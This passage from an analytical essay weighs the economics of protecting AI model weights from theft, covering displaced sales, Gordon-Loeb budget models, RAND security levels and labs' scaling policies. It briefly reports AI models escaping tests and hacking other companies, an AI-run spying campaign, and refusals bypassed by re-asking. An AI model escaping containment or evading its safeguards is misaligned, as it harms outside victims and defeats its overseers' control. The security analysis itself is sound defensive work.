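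*Months of advantage = g − a − s*

Open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general tasks. In hacking, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The table assumes the thief needs one month to set up the stolen model.

| When the thief takes the weights | General tasks (3-month gap) | Hacking (6.5-month gap) |
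|---|---|---|
| Four months before release | 6 months | 9.5 months |
| On the day of release | 2 months | 5.5 months |
| Two months after release | None | 3.5 months |

The most valuable weights to steal are therefore those of a model the developer hasn't released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Three months may be too short an estimate even for released models. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Closed models also tend to be more reliable and useful than open-weight models with similar scores, according to Interconnects' *My bets on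 open models, mid-2026* (2026). A thief might therefore keep a practical advantage for several months after a free model matched the stolen one's benchmark scores.

The gap before customers can legally download a similar model also limits the developer's direct loss. Suppose the gap is two months and a thief posts the weights online on release day. If the copies displace 1% of the developer's $4 billion in monthly sales during that time, the developer loses $80 million in revenue, of which $68 million is margin. After that, customers who want to stop paying can use the legal model, so the stolen one displaces few extra sales.

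If distillation helps Chinese laboratories keep up, stopping it would leave their free models further behind and keep stolen weights valuable for longer.

### States and criminals with a stolen model

A foreign intelligence service that uses a stolen model does not take sales from the developer, so the harm falls on others, such as a power company whose network the service attacks. The same is true if a government uses the model to help design weapons.

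Research on stolen weights is different because it can lead to a competing product. Dave Banerjee thinks a rival laboratory would learn little from the weights alone, since they show how a model is built but not how the developer trained it. He acknowledges that a thief who could steal the weights might well have taken the training methods too.

He sees more value in having a stolen model do research. In his example, OpenAI has an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast, and a country steals it for its own laboratories. Those laboratories could then do in six months research that would otherwise take two and a half years.

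The thief could also use the stolen model to train others. It could collect as much of the model's full reasoning as its chips allowed, without having to go through resellers, rely on summaries of the reasoning or get past classifiers. If a national laboratory trained a better model this way and published it, some of the developer's customers might switch to it. Theft by a state may therefore displace many sales in the third year even if it displaces none in the first.

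*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft can endanger developers' businesses and erase "potentially years" of a country's technological lead. That seems too long for the theft of a model already on sale, because open-weight models are only months behind. A loss of years is more plausible if repeated thefts gave a rival each new model before its release and sped up the rival's own research.

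Criminals would want stolen weights mainly to run a model without safeguards. The developer can't block their requests, and they can often alter the weights to undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Attackers can also use open-weight models for hacking, without stealing anything. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by asking again. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser. The model built these attacks by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

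The extra harm from a theft is therefore mostly what criminals can do with the stolen model in the months before a free model catches up. Without a theft, others can use those months to protect themselves. For example, a bank with access to the best closed model can look for weaknesses in its systems before criminals have anything as good. A theft on release day would take away that head start.

The head start was already shrinking by mid-2026, when AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. But two closed models had made unusually large advances that April, and AISI couldn't tell whether open-weight models would match them as quickly. Stealing a model just after such an advance could do much more harm than stealing an ordinary one.

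The displacement rate for criminals may be slightly above zero, because some already pay for access. The Chinese studio that ran the dating-app scheme could have stopped using resellers if it had its own copy of Claude, and Anthropic would then have stopped receiving whatever those resellers paid. But an honest developer would have closed the accounts anyway once it found them, so it shouldn't count that money as a loss from the theft.

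### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

Several developers have lost control of weights in the past, though none of the models was as valuable as today's best.

NovelAI sells subscriptions to a service that writes stories and draws pictures. It added its image generator on 3 October 2022 and was hacked within days. Copies of the model spread across the internet, letting anyone use what the company had reserved for paying users, according to Analytics India Magazine. People could run the model on a good home computer, which would be impossible with a large modern language model.

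Nieman Lab reported that the company had to pause its service for emergency maintenance after the hacking and a surge of visitors, largely from Japan and South Korea. Its owner, Anlatan, also complained to the code-hosting site GitHub about a user who was distributing its model and code, for the second time.

Anlatan's business survived the 2022 leak. Five months later, the company was among the first to get Nvidia's new H100 chips through a cloud provider, according to CoreWeave (2023), and it was still adding more in 2024 (NovelAI, 2024). It might have grown faster without the leak, but there are no public sales figures to check. By August 2024, less than two years after the leak, the original image model was so outdated that NovelAI published the weights itself for research and personal use.

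Meta made its LLaMA language model available to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted the weights online. Meta wasn't selling access to the model, so it had no sales to lose. In July, it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download (timeline in Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*).

In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that Miqu was one of its old models, which an employee of an early customer had leaked. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, responded lightly, suggesting that whoever posted it should credit Mistral. Mistral released a stronger model the following month. There is no public estimate of lost sales.

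Of these companies, only NovelAI had just started selling the leaked model as a main product. Its case also conflicts with the finding of no confirmed thefts, unless that finding covers only the leading developers' models. The three leaks show that a company can survive losing its weights, especially if it has a better model ready. They are weak evidence of what would happen if someone published a model that brought in billions of dollars a month.

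### What misuse could cost the developer indirectly

A developer could lose money if the public learned that terrorists or criminals had used its stolen model, even if that use didn't replace any sales. Customers might leave, victims might sue and a government might intervene.

Customers have some reason to worry about a theft. A bank might decide that a company unable to protect its most valuable files can't protect other people's either, even though the weights don't contain the bank's current messages to Claude. If 1% of Anthropic's business had left for this reason in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would have lost $169 million in revenue and about $144 million in margin. Either figure is more than the $68 million from the leak in the earlier example, and the loss could continue every quarter.

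So far, customers seem to forgive a lot. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) notes that in autumn 2025 Anthropic disclosed a large spying campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. The attackers had used Claude, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue still more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

In that third quarter, news came out that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped from tests and hacked other companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called his company's case "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The news may have slowed Anthropic's growth that quarter, but it clearly didn't cause customers to leave in large numbers. These incidents are only loosely comparable to theft, because the companies could fix their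 tests, whereas a developer can't get stolen weights back.

Winning damages from the developer would be difficult in practice. A pensioner cheated by a gang's letters would probably have to show which model wrote them, that the gang had a stolen copy, and that the developer had been careless with it. The developer could answer that a free model would have written the same letters. A hospital group that lost $300 million in an attack that was impossible with a free model would have a stronger case and more money for lawyers. No theft from a leading developer has been confirmed, so there is no known payout to use as a guide.

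A government could do the most damage to a developer's revenue by ordering it to withdraw its models until it improved its security. If those models brought in half of the developer's $4 billion in monthly sales, a two-week suspension would cost it about $1 billion in revenue and $850 million in margin, less whatever customers spent on its other models instead. Claims Journal reported that the break-in at Hugging Face led to new calls for curbs on AI. A theft followed by a serious attack would presumably lead to stronger calls.

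Criminal use of a stolen model therefore doesn't cost the developer sales, but it could still reduce profit. There is little evidence that bad publicity alone has cost developers much. But a suspension could cost more than all the sales a stolen model would displace, so even a small chance of one is worth taking seriously.

All these costs depend on someone discovering the theft. If a discovered theft would cost the developer $1 billion and there is a 10% chance of discovery, the expected cost is $100 million. Better monitoring that raised the chance to 50% would raise the expected cost to $500 million, so a developer that cares only about money has a reason to limit its monitoring. But such a developer also has a reason to monitor, because finding the break-in lets it stop the thief from returning to steal its next model.

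A thief who posts the weights online or sells access to them will probably be discovered. Dave Banerjee points out that a foreign state, by contrast, has strong reasons to stay hidden, because exposure would harm its relations with the United States and lead developers to tighten their security. The state could use stolen models against other countries for years without the developer losing a customer or receiving a legal complaint.

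## What a developer gains from spending on security

A developer gains from security spending by avoiding losses rather than earning revenue, so the right budget depends on how much a successful attack would cost and how much each extra dollar lowers the chance of one.

Economists often start from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which sets out how much a company should pay to protect information such as a customer list or a strategic plan. The same calculation applies to model weights, with some important exceptions.

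### The best budget against one threat

Suppose a thief is certain to try to steal a developer's weights. Let *v* be the chance that the theft succeeds if the developer adds no security, *z* the amount it spends on adding some, and *a* a measure of how much each dollar achieves. One of Gordon and Loeb's formulas for the remaining chance of theft is

*S*(*z*) = *v*/(*az* + 1)

The risk falls as spending rises, but each dollar does less than the one before, and no budget brings the risk to zero. If a theft would cost the developer *L*, its total expected cost is the money it spends plus the loss it still risks:

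*z* + *vL*/(*az* + 1)

One more dollar of security reduces the expected loss by *vaL*/(*az* + 1)². The developer should keep spending until that saving has fallen to one dollar. At that point *az* + 1 equals √(*vaL*), so the best budget is

*z* = (√(*vaL*) − 1)/*a*

If *vaL* is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than it costs, and the developer should spend nothing.

The table uses a hypothetical developer with *v* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.05, where money is measured in millions of dollars. Before any spending on security, a thief has a 20% chance of success, and the first $20 million halves that chance. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The table compares the security budget that minimises the developer's own cost with the one that minimises the total cost to everyone, including the developer.

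| | Developer's choice | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $43m | $180m |
| Chance of theft | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Developer's expected loss | $63m | $20m |
| Everyone else's expected loss | $569m | $180m |
| Total cost | $676m | $380m |

The higher budget would make the developer about $94 million worse off and everyone else about $389 million better off, for a net gain of about $296 million. The developer's expected cost would be $200 million, the same as with no added security, so a company that considers only money has no reason to spend that much.

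The same problem affects ordinary businesses. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that companies may rationally spend too little on cybersecurity because part of the damage from an attack falls on others.

The developer's $43 million is about 22% of the $200 million it could expect to lose without added security. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of formulas, the best budget never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. The first family includes the formula above, for which the limit is 25%. In the second, the remaining risk is *v* raised to the power *az* + 1.

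The proof assumes that the company cares only about its average loss, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion like a certain loss of $100 million. It also assumes that the company faces one threat and makes one decision, and that every dollar spent on security reduces the risk, with no large fixed cost to pay first. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, so the proof doesn't cover the thefts of AI models that worry governments most.

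Gordon and Loeb's 37% ceiling doesn't always hold, even within their own framework. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed formulas that meet all their conditions but make the best budget almost 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the best budget came close to 100%. For example, if the risk falls in proportion to spending and $190 million removes it completely, the developer should spend the full $190 million to avoid an expected loss of $200 million.

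Willemson also saw no reason to think that either of the original formulas describes a real system. There is no known theft from a leading developer, so there is no data for estimating *v* or *a* for AI models. The invented case is therefore a better guide to who underspends than to how much anyone should spend.

In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) extended the model to cover losses to outsiders. They found that counting these losses raises the best budget by at most 37% of what outsiders could expect to lose without added security. In the invented case that expected loss is $1.8 billion, so the limit is about $660 million. The budget rises by far less, from $43 million to $180 million.

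### When the thief takes no customers

Suppose the displacement rate is close to zero, so the developer loses little or nothing, while the harm to everyone else stays at $9 billion.

| Developer's loss from a theft | Developer spends | Chance of theft | Best budget for everyone | Net gain from the best budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000m | $43m | 6.3% | $180m | $296m |
| $500m | $25m | 8.9% | $175m | $505m |
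| $200m | $8m | 14.1% | $172m | $946m |
| $100m | $0 | 20% | $171m | $1,458m |
| $0 | $0 | 20% | $170m | $1,441m |

When the developer's own loss shrinks, the security budget that would be best for everyone hardly changes, because most of the harm falls on others. But the developer spends nothing on security once its loss falls to $100 million.

The gap can also widen when the attacker is harder to stop. Suppose each dollar of security spending is only a tenth as effective against a foreign intelligence service, so *a* is 0.005. With the original losses of $1 billion and $9 billion, the developer's best budget falls from $43 million to zero, while the best budget for everyone rises from $180 million to $432 million.

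Gordon and Loeb's other formula gives a similar result for very exposed information. In one of their examples, a company with $400,000 at risk should spend nothing if an attack has less than about a 10% chance of success, because the information is already safe enough. It should also spend nothing if the chance is above about 70%, because lowering the chance would cost too much. A developer that believes a determined state will get in anyway might also decide to spend nothing.

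### Dividing money between threats

A real developer faces many threats at once. If the last dollar it spends against fraud saves $2 and another dollar spent against rivals would save $5, it should move money from fraud to rivals until the last dollar spent on each saves the same amount.

The next example has four threats. Each attack again has a 20% chance of success without added security, and a dollar is equally effective against all of them.

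| Threat | Developer's loss | Everyone else's loss | Saving to the developer from its first dollar | Developer spends | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | $900m | $700m | $9 | $40m | $60m |
| Theft of weights by a rival | $1,600m | $0 | $16 | $60m | $60m |
| Theft of weights by a state | $144m | $9,856m | $1.44 | $4m | $180m |
| Theft of weights by terrorists | $100m | $4,800m | $1 | $0 | $120m |

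The developer spends the ideal amount on keeping out rivals, because it bears all the harm they cause. It spends two-thirds of the ideal amount on preventing fraud and almost nothing on keeping out states and terrorists.

A tight budget makes this worse. With only $40 million to spend on security, the developer would put about $26 million into stopping rivals, $14 million into stopping fraud and nothing into stopping states. This is because the last dollar spent on each of the first two would save it $3.06, while the first dollar spent on stopping a state would save only $1.44.

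A single security measure could stop several kinds of thief, because anyone who wants a model's weights has to copy a very large file out of a data centre, whether they work for a competitor or a spy agency. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, suggests making use of this. A model with a trillion weights takes up a few terabytes, and hardly anyone at the company needs direct access to the file, so a developer could limit how fast unusual data leaves the building. At one megabyte a second, two terabytes would take 23 days to copy, which would give the security team time to notice.

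Suppose a measure like this works equally well against rivals, states and terrorists. The developer can then weigh its cost against the combined losses from all three, $1,844 million, which makes the best budget $66 million. That is only $2 million more than it would have spent on separate measures, but the chance of theft by a state falls from 16.7% to 4.7%, and by terrorists from 20% to 4.7%. Money the developer spends to protect itself from competitors therefore also reduces the expected loss to everyone else, from $2.6 billion to about $680 million.

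Even then, society as a whole would be better off if the developer spent $237 million. A measure that stops a rival may still fail against a state, which can threaten an engineer's family or tamper with equipment before it reaches the data centre. Some of the cheapest ways to deter a rival, such as suing it, have no effect on an intelligence service. The more a developer relies on such methods, the less its efforts to protect itself also protect everyone else.

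### Security that works only above a threshold

In Gordon and Loeb's formula, every dollar spent on security adds some protection, but this may not hold against a capable state. If a developer puts guards at every door but lets any engineer copy the weights to a laptop, most of what it spent on guards is wasted.

The formula can include a fixed cost that the developer must pay before any other spending helps. In the original example, the developer's best budget saves it $94 million compared with adding no security. If the fixed cost exceeds that, the developer will spend nothing. But the best budget for society saves $1.62 billion in total, so the spending would still be worthwhile at a fixed cost of, say, $1 billion.

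The strongest protection could have a large fixed cost. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment. A developer that starts now would pay for years of work before it had any protection against the most capable states, while its competitors could spend similar sums on new models.

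Spending more on security may also do little to protect a developer against states. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, published in The Cipher Brief, reports that some experts think commercial security products currently cannot defend internet-connected systems against state attackers. If those experts are right, a developer that doubles its spending on such products will mostly gain protection against criminals and competitors.

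### Slower research and releases

Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that the main drawback of security is lost time. If fewer employees can use the weights, fewer of them can help improve the model. If teams can't discuss their work with each other, mistakes may last longer. Staff already dislike carrying a separate company phone, and they would be even less happy about having to leave all their electronics at the door.

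He wrote this soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, when he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company in that position could not accept a measure that slowed research by half, or one that annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor. Most measures do much less harm than that, but he expected that adopting all of them at once would seriously disrupt a company.

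Delaying releases can cost a developer more than the security itself. Suppose a developer sells $4 billion of access a month, and new checks delay each of its four yearly releases by two weeks. If it loses 3% of its sales during each delay, it loses about $204 million in margin over the year, more than the $180 million budget in the example.

If every dollar spent on security also causes two dollars of losses from delay, the developer's best security budget falls from $43 million to about $16 million, and the chance of theft rises to 11%. Society often loses less from delay than the developer does, because a customer who switches to an equally good rival costs the developer a sale but does little harm to anyone else.

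Brundage concludes that developers should concentrate on protecting the weights. An employee can memorise a training method and describe it to a new employer in two sentences, so stopping such leaks would mean restricting nearly every conversation. Weights are easier to protect because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. People can also use a model without direct access to its weights, so a developer can restrict access to the file without disrupting most employees' work.

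This is a good argument for starting with the weights, but it doesn't give a developer any extra financial reason to do so. It lowers the cost of protection without increasing the loss from a theft.

### Breaches that nobody discovers

Brundage notes that an undiscovered break-in may harm users and national security without costing the developer anything. If the $1 billion loss in the example occurs only when the break-in is discovered, a 50% chance of discovery reduces the developer's best security budget from $43 million to $25 million, and a 10% chance reduces it to zero.

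Customers struggle to judge a company's security. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a paper from the Bank of Canada, models companies whose security spending protects both themselves and their clients, but whose clients can't see how much they spend. In the model, companies try to signal that they are secure but invest too little.

A bank choosing between two AI models can measure which one writes better code, but it can't easily tell which developer has better protection against spies. If one developer spends an extra $100 million on security and the other spends the same amount on a better model, the second will probably win more customers.

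### Security that helps competitors

Some security work is useful to the whole industry. Suppose a project to design safer chips costs $300 million and would save each of five developers $100 million. None of them would pay for it alone, but if they split the cost, each would pay $60 million and come out $40 million ahead.

Brundage has two projects of this kind in mind. One is confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it. He wrote that, by most accounts, it could not yet handle models as large as those the leading companies sell. The other is free, well-documented software that lets employees use and adjust a model without being able to copy it.

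One developer's weak security can also undo the benefit of another's good security, as it can with distillation. If two companies have similar models and only one protects its weights well, a thief can steal the other's. The stolen copy may then compete with the better-protected company or help someone attack its customers.

### Providers and the firms that use their models

Companies that build products on a developer's model might pay the developer to be more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines this possibility for harmful mistakes made by the model, rather than for security failures.

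In one example, several travel agencies use the same model to answer customers' questions. The model sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages an agency's reputation. The developer that sells access to the model suffers no direct loss. It first decides how much to spend on making the model safer, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for travellers.

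Tsoy uses the same mathematical form as Gordon and Loeb for the link between spending and accidents. The provider has some reason to invest because the agencies will pay more for a safer model, but it has to share the gain with them. If an improvement would save the agencies $100 million and the provider can capture half of that through higher fees, the provider won't spend more than $50 million on it.

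The shortfall can be larger than one would expect from the provider's share. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power, and the agencies pay a subscription and do some training of their own. If the provider's safety training carries over only partly to the agencies' work (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the provider does about a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies would be willing to pay it more as a group, but each negotiates alone.

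By contrast, each agency tends to invest more than would be best for the agencies' combined profits, because a safer chatbot takes business from competitors. This competition can make up for some of the provider's underinvestment.

The study covers everyday safety defects and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that the provider isn't liable for accidents, although the results are similar in an extension where the provider is liable. The study therefore can't show how much developers underspend on protecting weights.

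Customers suffer when thieves steal their API keys, so they may pay more for a service that lets them cap their spending. But when thieves steal a model's weights, the victims are often people who never bought anything from the developer. Someone defrauded by a gang using the stolen model, for example, isn't a subscriber who could pay more for better security. If a provider underinvests in security when its own customers bear the harm, it has even less reason to invest when other people do.

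### What a trillion-dollar developer has at stake

All of these examples use fairly small private losses. A company worth more than a trillion dollars could lose far more, and that might be enough to make it protect its models well.

Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, and a theft would reduce its value by 2%, or $30 billion. With the same *v* and *a*, its best budget is $326 million, which leaves a 1.2% chance of theft. If the theft would still cost everyone else $9 billion, the best budget for everyone is $375 million, which leaves a 1.0% chance. The two budgets are now close, and spending the larger amount would cost the developer only about $6 million net.

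A company like Anthropic could easily afford a security budget of $375 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's funds in October 2026 at about $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The security budget would be less than 0.3% of its funds.

The company might spend more than the amount the formula gives. Gordon and Loeb assumed that the company is indifferent to risk itself, and they acknowledged that this becomes unrealistic when a loss could be enormous. Founders who have most of their wealth in one company would probably pay extra to avoid a small chance of ruin.

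The assumed 2% loss in company value is the weak point of this estimate. A leaked model that displaced $80 million in sales, as in the previous section's example, would reduce a $1.5 trillion company's value by less than 0.01%. Even a two-week suspension that cost $850 million in margin would reduce it by less than 0.06%. A theft would cost $30 billion only if it damaged the company's long-term prospects, for instance by letting a rival catch up permanently.

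That could happen with an unreleased model that is very good at AI research. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the filing warns that the company will lose to its rivals without such AI. If he is right, Anthropic has the strongest financial reason to protect the models that would be most dangerous in a rival's hands.

The argument is much weaker when an intelligence service uses a stolen model to spy on other governments, because the developer keeps its lead over its competitors and its value may not fall at all. The argument also fails if the loss to others is large enough. If a theft would cost everyone else $1 trillion, the security budget that is best for everyone combined rises to about $2 billion, while the budget that is best for the developer stays at $326 million.

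A developer may want to stop a state attacker but be unable to. War on the Rocks (2025) compares leading AI companies to private nuclear facilities and calls it "a recipe for failure" to expect them to hold off a determined state alone. A rich company can hire excellent engineers, but it can't require an intelligence agency to share what it knows about planned attacks. The summary of the talk on model weights likewise concludes that developers will probably need government expertise as well as better incentives.

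A very large developer has good reason to protect its best models from competitors, and the same security will often protect them from other thieves too. But its wealth is little reason to expect that it will protect them adequately against a state that steals quietly and never competes with it.

### Why investors fund models that states could steal

Peter Jordan's blog post *Hot Take* describes a puzzle about investment in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If anyone could steal a model as soon as a company had trained it, nobody would make money from training one. States probably can steal models from the leading developers, so investors should be reluctant to fund AGI. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build it.

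Anthropic warned investors in its share filing that its model weights are high-value targets for theft by states and that distillation could let competitors launch cheaper products, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of the filing.

Investors fund AI developers despite the risk of theft partly because a state can steal a model without taking the developer's customers. Investors are paying for future profits, which come from customers who need a reliable service, technical help and a company they can sue if something goes wrong. A spy agency with a copy of the weights does not provide these. Investors also still fund films, although people can often download pirated copies within days of release.

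A stolen model also loses its lead within months, as the developer releases new ones. *Lock Down the Labs*, a *Situational Awareness* essay about protecting AI from China, argues that stealing one file would let an adversary match trillions of dollars of investment. The adversary would keep up only until the next model came out, unless it stole that one too or used the first to build something better.

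A rough calculation suggests that investors might care little about ordinary thefts. Suppose thieves post three models online every year, and each leak costs the developer $68 million in margin, as in the earlier example. The developer loses about $200 million a year. If investors value it at 20 times its annual profit, its value falls by $4 billion, which is 0.4% of a trillion-dollar company. Its share price can move by more than that on a normal day.

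The puzzle is harder to dismiss for the kind of AGI Jordan has in mind. If most of a developer's value depends on being the only company with a system that can do almost any job, a single theft could destroy it. Investors may not believe in that future, or may expect security to improve before it arrives. They may also think that a company with enough chips and customers would still earn large profits after a theft. Any of these beliefs could explain the amounts they have invested, so those amounts are weak evidence that the models are safe from theft.

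Jordan concludes from his puzzle that if poor security discourages investment in AGI, better security could encourage companies to race towards it. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* makes a similar argument about countries. A country that can keep its weights secret gains a longer lead from being first, and its rivals have more to lose from coming second.

The effect on companies is probably small, since investors have already put in well over $100 billion despite the risk of theft. Governments may respond more strongly because they care about military advantage as well as profit. Jordan sets misuse aside, but accepts that the case for better security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about it.

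If investors did worry about theft, a developer could profit from reassuring them. Better security that raised the value of a trillion-dollar company by 0.1% would be worth $1 billion to its shareholders, more than five times the $180 million budget in the original example. But investors have the same difficulty as the bank choosing between two models. They can read a developer's promises about security, but few can check whether its weights are safe.

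## How AI companies have decided what to protect

Outsiders can read a developer's security promises but can't inspect its defences. The usual scale for comparing those promises comes from RAND (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies.

### RAND's five levels

Each level describes an attacker that a developer should be able to stop. The table follows *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, except for the SL1 example, which is invented.

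| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Someone who tries a few common passwords |
| SL2 | Criminals looking for easy targets | A gang that sends the same fake email to thousands of companies |
| SL3 | Well-resourced groups with no state behind them | Lapsus$, which stole 71,000 employee usernames and passwords from Nvidia |
| SL4 | Weaker states, and strong states with more important targets | An intelligence service that ranks the developer 400th on its list |
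| SL5 | The most capable states when they badly want the weights | China's theft of designs for the F-35 fighter |

Lapsus$ got into Nvidia by tricking people, without using any secret flaws in software. The most capable states can both trick people and use secret flaws. One tool that an Israeli company sold to governments could take over an iPhone by sending it a message the owner didn't have to open.

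RAND's measures for SL3 include software that lets employees use a model but not copy its weights. Anthropic published a list of other measures in October 2024, when it was planning its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3. An employee who needed the weights would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and accept temporary access. Fake weights on the company's network would set off an alarm if an intruder accessed them, and specialists would search the offices for listening devices.

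SL5 is much harder to achieve because customers need constant online access to the model, which limits how far a developer can isolate its computers. In February 2024, the speaker whose talk the table is based on guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3.

### What triggers stronger protection

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that tie stronger security to the harm a model could do if misused, rather than to its revenue.

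The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in early December, with two 2025 documents: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most details of the 2025 documents come from AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety promises.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
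| Trigger | Help with chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by the AI itself, automated research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" |
| Strongest security described | About SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry | A "Critical" standard, to be defined later | About SL4, as a recommendation |
| Attackers left out | Under ASL-3, states that target the company and sophisticated insiders | Not specified | By implication, top states at their most determined |
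| Depends on rivals | Yes | Partly | Yes |

A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses another if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Neither threshold depends on the model's revenue, so a model that Anthropic does not sell could still cross either one.

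The frameworks deal with severe risks to the public, and a company can protect its own sales without making a public promise. The frameworks therefore don't prove that developers care more about public safety than about revenue. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic dropped distillation from the attacks that its basic security standard had to stop, because the models under that standard weren't yet dangerous. But by 2026 it was fighting distillation on a large scale.

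In May 2025, the month it released its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic made a more controversial change by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. It reasoned that jailbreaks, tricks that get a model past its safeguards, were more likely than stolen weights to give large numbers of people dangerous help with weapons. It also argued that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights.

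AI Lab Watch, a blog, suspects that Anthropic changed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one in time. It also points out that outsiders can hack employees' accounts, so a company that is vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for a jailbreak that thousands of would-be poisoners could share, but it is less convincing for spying, where one stolen copy of the model is enough.

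The exclusion also fits poorly with the idea that developers protect revenue first. Anthropic could lose customers if an engineer sold the weights to a competitor, so a company that put revenue first would want to stop that engineer. Leaving an attacker out of a public standard means only that the company doesn't promise to stop them. Anthropic probably does try to stop such insiders, since its 2024 plans included a programme against insider threats.

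OpenAI's framework is harder to judge because it doesn't specify which attackers the company expects to withstand. AI Lab Watch thought the framework's "High" security standard sounded like SL2 or slightly better. The framework's capability thresholds seem to have had some effect, since OpenAI reports adding security controls in June 2025 as its models approached the "High" threshold in biology.

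In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" in hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework by then (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it doesn't appear to have published the new version yet.

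### Promises that depend on rivals

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protection in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The next security standard, ASL-4, would have protected the model's weights against states, though Anthropic hadn't yet worked out the details. As an exception to the promise, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

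The February revision made this dependence on rivals central to the policy. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second group includes protection at about SL4, and Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For its own part, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, research more ambitious security, and publish regular reports on its progress and remaining risks.

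Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused development alone, the world could become less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in certain circumstances. If it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is under control. If every competitor with such a model can already make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

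Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, in which a competitor is two months behind and nobody knows how good its security is. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to it. Companies reveal little about their security, so Anthropic would rarely have the "strong evidence" about competitors that the second promise requires.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that almost nothing in the policy now constrains decisions about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. The criticism is fair for releases, because outside reviewers and published goals make it more embarrassing for Anthropic to break its plans but don't stop it from going ahead.

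OpenAI's exception in the 2025 framework is narrower. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain better protected than the competitor. Google DeepMind describes its security levels as recommendations for the industry, and says it may follow them only if others do.

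These exceptions are more reasonable when the companies' models are equally good, since a spy could steal the model from the less secure company instead. But if the more secure company's model is a year ahead, a competitor's weak security is no reason for that company to relax its own, since the spy can't get the better model anywhere else.

### Whether SL4 is enough

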